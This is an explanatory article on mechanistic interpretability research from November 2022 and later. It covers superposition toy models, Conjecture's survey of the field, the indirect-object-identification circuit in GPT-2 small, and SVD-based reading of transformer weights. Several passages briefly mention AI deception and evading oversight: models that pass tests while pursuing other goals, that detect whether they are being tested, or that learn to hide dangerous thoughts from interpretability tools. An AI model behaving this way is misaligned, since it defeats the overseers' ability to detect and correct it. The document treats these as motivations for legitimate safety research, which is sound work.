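# Mechanistic interpretability on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in November 2022

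## What researchers were trying to solve in November 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm the network runs. Weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, while activations are numbers the network computes for each input. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but the algorithm has no documentation because a training procedure produced it by adjusting millions or billions of weights until the outputs were good.

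In November 2022 a good deal of mechanistic interpretability research appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people concerned about advanced AI post and debate research. Within weeks, researchers at Redwood Research (a Californian nonprofit), Conjecture (a London company) and elsewhere traced how a small language model picks a name to finish a sentence, identified clusters of related words from a model's weights, and trained toy networks whose neurons mostly have one meaning each. They were motivated largely by safety. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and worried that such a system could behave well in every test while pursuing other goals. Understanding its algorithm might reveal problems the tests had missed.

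### One token through a transformer

These language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The example below follows the last token, "in", of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" through GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The model looks up the token "in" in a table to get its embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and adds another list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. Twelve layers follow, each with an attention part and an MLP part, and each part reads the residual stream and adds something to it. The final vector is therefore the starting value plus everything the layers added, which lets researchers ask how much any one component contributed.

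An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, and GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer. Two matrices describe a head. The QK matrix determines where the head attends by giving the vector x_i at the current position and the vector x_j at an earlier one the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights a_ij that add up to one. The OV matrix determines what the head writes, the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j. (The formulas leave out some rescaling.) In the example, a head whose QK matrix gives "in" and "Tower" a high score could move any information the stream at "Tower" already holds about a landmark in Paris to the stream at "in".

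The MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function that lets positive values through and flattens most negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get the logits, one score for each of about 50,000 tokens. If the model has recalled the fact correctly, "Paris" gets a high score.

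### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

To describe an algorithm, researchers need meaningful units, and the usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a name". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a September paper from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. Its working definition is roughly that a feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. The paper also treats features as directions in the space of activations. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The arithmetic of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", is consistent with this view.

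A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might consist of a few attention heads that carry the landmark's location forward and some neurons that raise the logit of "Paris". Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, or knockout, in which they replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see how the network's behaviour changes. Using the average often disrupts the network less, because a zero can throw off later layers for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

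Neurons are the obvious place to look for features, and some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to exactly one. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. For example, Chris Olah and colleagues had found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron makes a circuit very hard to read, because a weight from it to the next layer may be there for the cats or for the cars.

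### Superposition, and five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate one cause of polysemantic neurons. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The toy network they built takes as input a vector x of n numbers, each of which is a feature by construction, so nobody has to guess what the true features are. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then rebuild it:

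h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is the bias, a fixed offset for each output. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, giving more weight to features the experimenters declared important. Each column of W is the direction of one feature.

Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense, meaning almost always present, but begins to store extra features once they become sparse.

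When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is present 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by comparing h with that feature's direction, so any feature that is present also produces a false signal on the others, called interference, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. If the direction vectors have length one and there is no bias, the readings for features A to E, in order around the pentagon, are as follows.

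| Present, at full strength | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, C and D would read −0.81, but the ReLU sets them to zero without causing any error. The neighbours B and E show a faint false signal. When A and C are both present, B, which is absent, reads three times as strongly as either of them.

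Sparsity makes this interference tolerable. If five independent features each appear 5% of the time, 77% of inputs contain none of them, 20% contain exactly one and only about 2% contain two or more. If each appears 50% of the time, about 80% of inputs contain at least two. A negative bias can also reduce the faint signals, but it makes partly active features read too low. Silencing B and E completely when A is at full strength takes a bias of about −0.45 and somewhat longer arrows, and A at half strength then reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the bias was only slightly negative.

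"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports arrangements other than the pentagon. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, while others formed triangles or tetrahedra. The paper says this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

Individual neurons have no special meaning in that network, because rotating h and adjusting W to match leaves its output unchanged. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer too, features began to line up with individual neurons. The neurons were monosemantic when features were dense and became polysemantic as sparsity rose. Another version had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, although the exact method needs two neurons per feature. With sparse inputs, it learned to approximate the answer for more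 features than it had neurons. Networks could therefore use superposition to compute with features as well as store them, and "Toy Models of Superposition" suggested that real networks may be noisy versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Because of interference between features, the toy networks' vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

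"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that superposition can happen in a trained network. In 2022, its evidence that superposition is common in language models was circumstantial, mostly that the toy models' behaviour matched the polysemantic neurons researchers kept finding.

### Conjecture's survey of the field

Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), posted on 16 November, gives the best picture of what researchers made of all this. It draws on discussions among researchers from Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. Neel Nanda, Tristan Hume, Chris Olah, Ryan Greenblatt, William Saunders and several anonymous people commented or contributed. The post reports the discussions as Conjecture's team understood them, and the team warned that it may not represent the contributors' views. Its statements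 about what "most" researchers expect are impressions rather than counts.

Superposition comes first on Conjecture's list. Elhage and colleagues defined a solution to superposition as any method that lets researchers list all the features a network represents, and Conjecture repeated their three approaches to finding one.

- **Train models without superposition.** In the toy network a penalty on hidden activations is enough. In a language model the loss in performance could be large, because so many features are rare. Elhage and colleagues offered themselves as an example: models know who some of them are, although their names presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. They saw some promise in "mixture of experts" networks, which run only a fraction of their neurons on any input and can therefore afford more of them.
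- **Find an overcomplete set of features afterwards.** The model stays as it is, and researchers search for a set of directions, larger than the number of dimensions, such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few. Sparse autoencoders, which later became the standard tool, belong here. The worry in 2022 was scale.
- **Combine the two.** Training reduces superposition a little, which makes the later search easier. Elhage and colleagues argued that the first small reduction should cost almost nothing: a trained model sits near the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and near a minimum small changes hardly matter.

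Researchers at several organisations were already at work on these routes, though they disagreed about how central the problem was and how tractable.

Researchers wanted what Anthropic's researchers called enumerative safety, which meant listing all of a model's features in order to make claims about every one, for instance that none violates a certain rule. Elhage and colleagues recognised that a model that represents the world well will also represent deception, since the world contains it, so the presence of a deception feature doesn't show what the model does. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which requires knowing how the features connect as well as having the list. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter in an online textbook on AI safety, goes further and argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour and not from individual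 features. If so, a combination of features could be dangerous even if each one seemed safe when inspected.

Conjecture doubted that solving superposition would be enough to make neural networks interpretable. Its team had been blaming superposition "for rather a lot of our interpretability woes", but expected other barriers too. One was nonlinear representation, in which the same direction represents different features depending on how strong the activation is. Researchers who gave each direction a single label would sometimes be wrong, and might call a capable model safe after examining only the linear part of what it represents. There could also be kinds of representation that nobody knew how to recognise.

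Researchers also disagreed about how messy networks are inside. Some expected to find clearly identifiable features and circuits. Others expected dense, complicated compressions of correlations in the world, which no list of humanly understandable features would ever capture. Most, by Conjecture's account, stood somewhere in between. The disagreement mattered in practice because researchers who expected messy networks had little reason to look for particular circuits and would do better to build higher-level causal models of a network's behaviour in the settings that matter for safety.

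The advice on method was mostly about how researchers could avoid fooling themselves. It recommended practising where they could check the answer, on small networks trained for one task or networks compiled from a known program. This could tempt them to choose models or behaviours that seemed easy to interpret, which Redwood Research called "streetlight interpretability". The survey also called for shared model systems that researchers could study as biologists study fruit flies. InceptionV1 had served this purpose for image classifiers, but no transformer had yet. The ideal candidate would be open to everyone, with several copies trained from different random initialisations and snapshots from throughout training.

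Conjecture argued that the field should hold itself to stricter standards of evidence than biology, because claims about circuits are causal claims and experimenters can intervene on a network far more easily than on an animal. Researchers also hoped that models might soon automate some of the work by labeling neurons or directions and proposing experiments, and Conjecture researchers tried a version of this with GPT-3 later that month. Automation would not solve the problem of superposition, however, since an automatic label for a polysemantic neuron would still be a list of unrelated things.

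The survey describes several ways interpretability research could backfire. Better theory of deep learning might speed up AI capabilities, and developers might use interpretability to debug their models' skills. Armed forces might deploy systems they would otherwise distrust. Companies might use shallow interpretability results for "safety washing", giving others false confidence in a dangerous model. And if developers train a model to look good to an interpretability tool before the tool can withstand that pressure, they may train the model to hide dangerous thoughts.

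### An objection from irreducibility

On 17 November Peter S. Park commented under the survey and linked to an essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, which argues that this research cannot yield a reliable safety plan for AGI-scale models. The argument relies on computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out a system's future faster than by letting it run. Ecologists, for example, often cannot say what an invasive species will do to a lake, even though astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years. Park expected an AGI acting in a complicated environment to be similarly hard to predict, and concluded that the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that exact environment. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning. Park preferred simple restrictions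 on what an AI can do.

A commenter named Erik agreed that nobody will predict an AGI's every action from its internals, but argued that nobody needs to. No one can name the next move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, yet someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Whether a model is checking if it is still in a test is a similarly coarse question, and examining the internals might answer it with little effort. Running the model is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the survey, responded to the comparison with neuroscience by saying that experimenters can read every weight and activation of a network exactly, copy the network, and repeat an intervention at will, while neuroscientists can do almost none of this with a brain. Another reader, Beth, objected that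 the argument against predicting an AGI would also apply to people, who predict each other fairly well from goals and habits.

Park agreed with Beth, and told Millidge that the main point was scepticism about whether interpretability of AGI-scale models would progress fast enough. This is a much weaker claim than the one about irreducibility, and harder to dismiss. The replies show that coarse predictions from internals are possible in principle, but they include no example of anyone predicting a large model's intentions this way. Erik called the more detailed version of the test-detection story unrealistically optimistic.

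### What became of the list by 2026

Lee Sharkey, another of the survey's authors, later led a much larger review with co-authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Nanda and Saunders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed splitting a network into the right parts, validating explanations and automating the work as unsolved problems. But the 2022 list had treated superposition as a puzzle whose solution would reveal the features. By 2025 researchers had tried to solve it at scale with sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey and colleagues asked whether such methods find the right units at all, since they rely on the assumption of linear representation that Conjecture had flagged. The earlier "theories of impact" became a question of which specific goals the methods serve, and the survey's concerns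 about growth and coordination broadened into what the review calls socio-technical challenges.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey from February 2026, still lists superposition and polysemantic neurons among the key challenges. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. The result does not refute the 2022 diagnosis, because a circuit can consist of few neurons even if some of those neurons have more than one meaning. It does weaken the case that researchers must find an alternative to neurons before they can trace circuits.

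Laboratories now disagree on whether to seek a complete account of a model. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still described the goal as something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In December, Nanda (2025) announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up on near-complete reverse engineering. He called the plan to "fully reverse engineer the model so we can say for sure there's no deception" narrow. It is close to what enumerative safety had promised. His team changed course because sparse autoencoders, although good at suggesting hypotheses about a model nobody understood yet, did worse than much simpler methods whenever researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

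By 2026 this was a common view. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes researchers who had "abandoned the hope of One True Technique" and started over. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire explained their move from sparse autoencoders to the geometric structure of a model's internal representations. A complete list of separate directions would still leave out some of the meaning if much of it lies in the shapes that many activations form together.

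## How GPT-2 small works out which name comes next

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one left. They concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this rule. As far as they knew, this was the largest circuit traced in a language model by November 2022.

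The researchers built test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

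### Removing heads and patching paths

In its survey, Conjecture asked for causal evidence about circuits, and Wang and colleagues relied on two kinds of intervention. One was mean ablation, which knocks out a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". They averaged within each template, so the replacement keeps information about the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not about which name.

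The choice of sentences for the average strongly affects the results. In a forum post about the lessons of the project, the Redwood team said they had at first made the mistake of averaging over ordinary IOI sentences, and knocking out the heads that detect a repeated name seemed to do almost nothing. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name had been repeated.

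A knockout also mixes a head's direct effect with its indirect effect through later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates the two. It measures how a head affects one receiver, which may be a later head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name version, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
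3. Run the original once more with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the path from sender to receiver helped the model choose the right name. The team averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

### From the output back to the names

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backward. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the logits: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). At the final token, "to", these heads, called Name Mover Heads, place an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names, the team passed the representation of a name through each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with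 less than 20% for an average head.

Since these heads output whichever name they attend to, the next step was to find out why they attend to "Mary". Path patching into their queries pointed to four S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (the S stands for subject). These attend from "to" back to the second "John" and write information that steers the Name Movers away from him. Part of this information is a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid. The rest is a position signal, which identifies where the first "John" stands. The team separated the two by replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences, and measured these logit differences:

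| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 and −1 in the three rows. Position therefore affects the results more than twice as much as the name itself. Lengthening the start of the sentence changed nothing as long as the two "Johns" stayed the same distance apart, which suggests that the position signal encodes relative position.

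The position signal comes from heads at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "John", and Induction Heads attend to the token just after it, "went". The Induction Heads can find "went" because Previous Token Heads copy information about "John" onto its position. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns by raising the logit of "B" when a second "A" follows an earlier "A B". In this circuit, their output instead indicates where the first "John" is. When the team altered only the position information from the duplicate and induction heads, they got at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Altering only the name information gave less than 8%.

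| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
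| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute most once the Name Movers are gone |

### Negative heads and backup heads

The two Negative Name Movers make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

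The team found the backup heads when they knocked out all three Name Movers to check that they had missed nothing. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had barely contributed before now accounted for most of the answer, and head 10.7, which normally works against the circuit, had a positive effect. The team labelled the eight strongest new contributors Backup Name Movers, although their behaviour varies. Four act much like Name Movers, while one favours the subject. The team suspected that the model had learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

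Researchers now call this effect self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was partial and varied widely between prompts. In the IOI circuit, the negative heads explain some of it. McDougall and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is already about to predict. Without the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by that point, so 10.7 suppresses it less.

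Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on. They gradually shifted the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values to the values they take when the names in the sentence are swapped. The remaining signal, λ, is 1 when normal, 0 when neutral and −1 when fully reversed. For seven of the ten later heads they tested, the head's contribution to the right answer followed a straight line, a + γλ, with a negative slope γ. A true emergency backup would instead do nothing until λ reached some threshold, then jump. The seven heads already oppose the Name Movers in the intact model, and their opposition fades in proportion to the signal.

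The evidence for this is much better for head 10.7 than for the backup heads. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest, while two of Wang and colleagues' backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had no measurable slope. Another two, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot react to 9.6 and 9.9 because all four are in the same layer. The account also describes how the compensation works but not why training produces it.

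### Three tests for a circuit

Backup heads make circuits harder to test, because a circuit can perform well while leaving out parts the model uses. Wang and colleagues set three criteria, in which M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F of a set of components is the average logit difference when everything outside that set has its mean value.

- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
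- It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its heads, so that circuit and model still match after losing the same parts.
- It is minimal if every head v has some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that no head is there for nothing.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough for the task. C₁ alone is faithful but incomplete, because if all of C₁ is removed from both the proposed circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still does the task through C₂. C₁ and C₂ together are minimal, because each part of one matters once the other is removed.

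The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. On completeness, the team found small gaps when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which added heads to the removed set K one at a time to widen the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the whole effect. The sets it found mixed several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

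A simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no negative or backup heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would look better on faithfulness alone even though it leaves out more of the mechanism. It failed the completeness test more easily, since removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them was enough to show that it was incomplete. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

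Gong, Lu and colleagues developed a way to find the missing backups automatically in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). They measured how much the output changed when they removed each head, measured again with the Name Movers already removed, and ranked heads by the increase. Known backup heads outranked other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete version of the circuit roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

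Even the 87% depends on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with small changes. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but knocked out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Scores fell when they replaced average activations with activations from individual three-name sentences, or ablated at every token position. The scores also varied so much between sentences that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single examples. A peer reviewer of the original paper had made a related objection, that averaging logit differences lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

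Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next, so the IOI circuit explains how the model picks between names. A researcher who also wanted to find the part that decides to output a name would have to use zero ablation, and would find a different circuit.

### Sentences that break the rule

If the model rules out repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time. In control sentences where the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. The result matched the prediction, but it is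 modest evidence for the circuit, since they acknowledged that people could have found such simple examples without knowing about the circuit.

The model still gets most of these sentences right, which the rule cannot explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar prompts. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with a second "Mary" and to 1.23 with a third. The circuit's logit difference changed much less, from 3.12 to 2.72 with a second "Mary" and 3.17 with a third, and was higher than the model's in both cases.

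Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. To isolate the circuit, researchers disable every path outside it, including those that could carry information from the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-detecting heads. Only information from the second "John" still reaches them, so the heads always steer the prediction away from "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with some added connections from the extra names. The set of heads generalises better than the connections between them, and much better than the three-step rule.

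### The MLP layers and the model's mistakes

The largest omission is the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference. Knocking out any other single layer had little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone. The team also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. In their forum post, they added that the logit difference varied by about 40% between sentences for unknown reasons, and they suspected that each template uses a subtly different circuit. They had chosen the task largely because it looked easy to interpret, and warned that most behaviours might be harder.

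In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda discussed the paper on video with three of its authors and called its subject perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. The accompanying list of open problems includes the MLP layers, the encoding of position and what the negative heads do outside this task.

GPT-2 small gets slightly under 1% of ordinary IOI sentences wrong, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. Mostly it does not. They also tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC deletes connections one by one wherever the output distribution barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a mask that keeps only a few. All three try to match the model's full output, errors included. The results under mean ablation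 were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (1 is ideal) | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Zhang and colleagues could trace the causes of many of these errors, which counts against dismissing them as noise that an explanation of the model's successes need not cover. When they restored 63 omitted components, each a head at a particular position, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

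Replacing the object with "snack" in the information the restored heads were reading brought back the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Whether John is giving Mary a bone or a snack therefore affects which name the model picks, partly through the S-Inhibition Heads, and the three-step rule doesn't account for this. For someone who wants to know why a model fails, which is the usual concern in safety, this gap matters more than the missing 13% of the logit difference.

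### The same task in other models

Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, noted for Nanda's list that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does IOI by composing MLP layers. Even models with the same architecture can differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of sets of heads with their outputs on another prompt, looking for the smallest set that reliably changed the answer to match. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five other models with its architecture, trained the same way as one another except for the random seed, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, so their scores would not have revealed the difference. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

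Models are more alike below the level of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reversed the answer in all six models it studied, including GPT-2 small, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2, by intervening on a small set of directions in the activations. It looked for these directions at the second mention of the subject and at the end of the sentence, where Wang and colleagues' duplicate-detecting heads and Name Movers operate. Different models may therefore use different heads to pass similar information through the same points in a sentence. The head may also be too coarse a unit within GPT-2 small itself, since a 2025 paper split this circuit's heads into smaller parts with separate functions.

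## Reading word clusters from a transformer's weights

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture also looked for units smaller than an attention head, without running the model. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, they split weight matrices into directions and found that many correspond to lists of related words, such as words about recordings or newspapers.

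Millidge and Black were drawn to weights because studying activations shows only how a model handles the inputs a researcher happened to try. They compared their approach to checking a program's source code before running it, and hoped it could become a first line of defence against harmful behaviour. They acknowledged that because weights determine everything a model could do to an input, studying them reveals little about what the model does with a particular prompt, or about the extreme behaviour that matters most for safety.

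### A matrix as a sum of terms

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along a read direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a number σᵢ, called the singular value, and writes the result along a write direction uᵢ. All the directions have length one. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

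For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) is the sum of two terms:

| Term | Singular value | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

The input (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along the first read direction and 0.8 along the second, so the output is 10 × 0.6 = 6 along (1, 0) and 5 × 0.8 = 4 along (0, 1).

The number of terms equals the matrix's rank. In GPT-2 medium, the model Millidge and Black studied most, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, but each head projects the information it moves down to 64, so its OV matrix has 64 terms.

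### From directions to words

The method has three steps.

1. Decompose a head's OV matrix, or the input or output matrix of an MLP layer.
2. Take the singular vectors that have as many dimensions as the residual stream. For an MLP layer, these are the read directions of the input matrix and the write directions of the output matrix. An OV matrix has such vectors on both sides.
3. Multiply each vector by the de-embedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

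Other researchers had already applied the third step to the output vectors of single neurons. Millidge and Black tried the earlier researchers' code and concluded that the published examples were cherry-picked and that most neurons were polysemantic, so they turned to singular directions.

Their best examples come from layer 22 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. In head 10, the second direction corresponds to words about writing, the third and fourth to recordings, the fifth and sixth to journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh to social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 deals mostly with places, although one of its directions is about computer operating systems. Head 3 has no overall theme, but has separate directions for cold, rain, the undead and animals. Some of head 2's directions track punctuation, and others make no sense to a human reader.

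Each direction gives two equally valid lists of tokens, those that score highest along u and those that score highest along −u, because reversing both u and v leaves the term unchanged. For the first direction, the two lists are almost always the most common and the rarest tokens. Brown, who had applied SVD to image networks, similarly reported that the top direction was harder to interpret than the rest, and that in one network it often responded to a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

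Sometimes the two lists are opposites, as with fire and ice in head 3. A single direction can represent both topics, like the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, because a text about fire is usually not about ice. The post is inconsistent about which head contains this direction, however, and one passage places "fire" in head 1.

### Counting the readable directions

To find out how common such clusters are, Millidge and Black first labelled 40 directions by hand in the input matrix of each of the 24 MLP layers. The 960 directions took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions with several themes and most doubtful cases. The share they accepted was higher in deeper layers. It also varied with a direction's place in the list of singular vectors. The first direction was meaningless,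 the ones after it were clear, and the share declined further down the list.

Doing the same for the OV matrices would have taken around 100 hours, so they used GPT-3. They framed the task as a verbal aptitude test in which GPT-3 had to name what a list of words had in common or state that the words had no shared meaning. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. To counter this, they made most of the worked examples in the prompt meaningless lists, and they counted a direction only if GPT-3 also judged the proposed theme to be right when given a second prompt.

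They ran this on the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. GPT-3 accepted about 40–50% of the directions in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. Unlike the rate from hand labeling, its acceptance rate stayed at roughly 70–80% throughout the list of singular vectors, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency.

The prompt may explain part of the disagreement. One of its worked examples gives "prepositions" as the correct theme for a list that includes "the", "and" and several punctuation marks. Lists of very common tokens are typical of the first direction, which people had marked as meaningless, so the example may have led GPT-3 to accept them. The example would not explain why GPT-3's judgments showed no decline further down.

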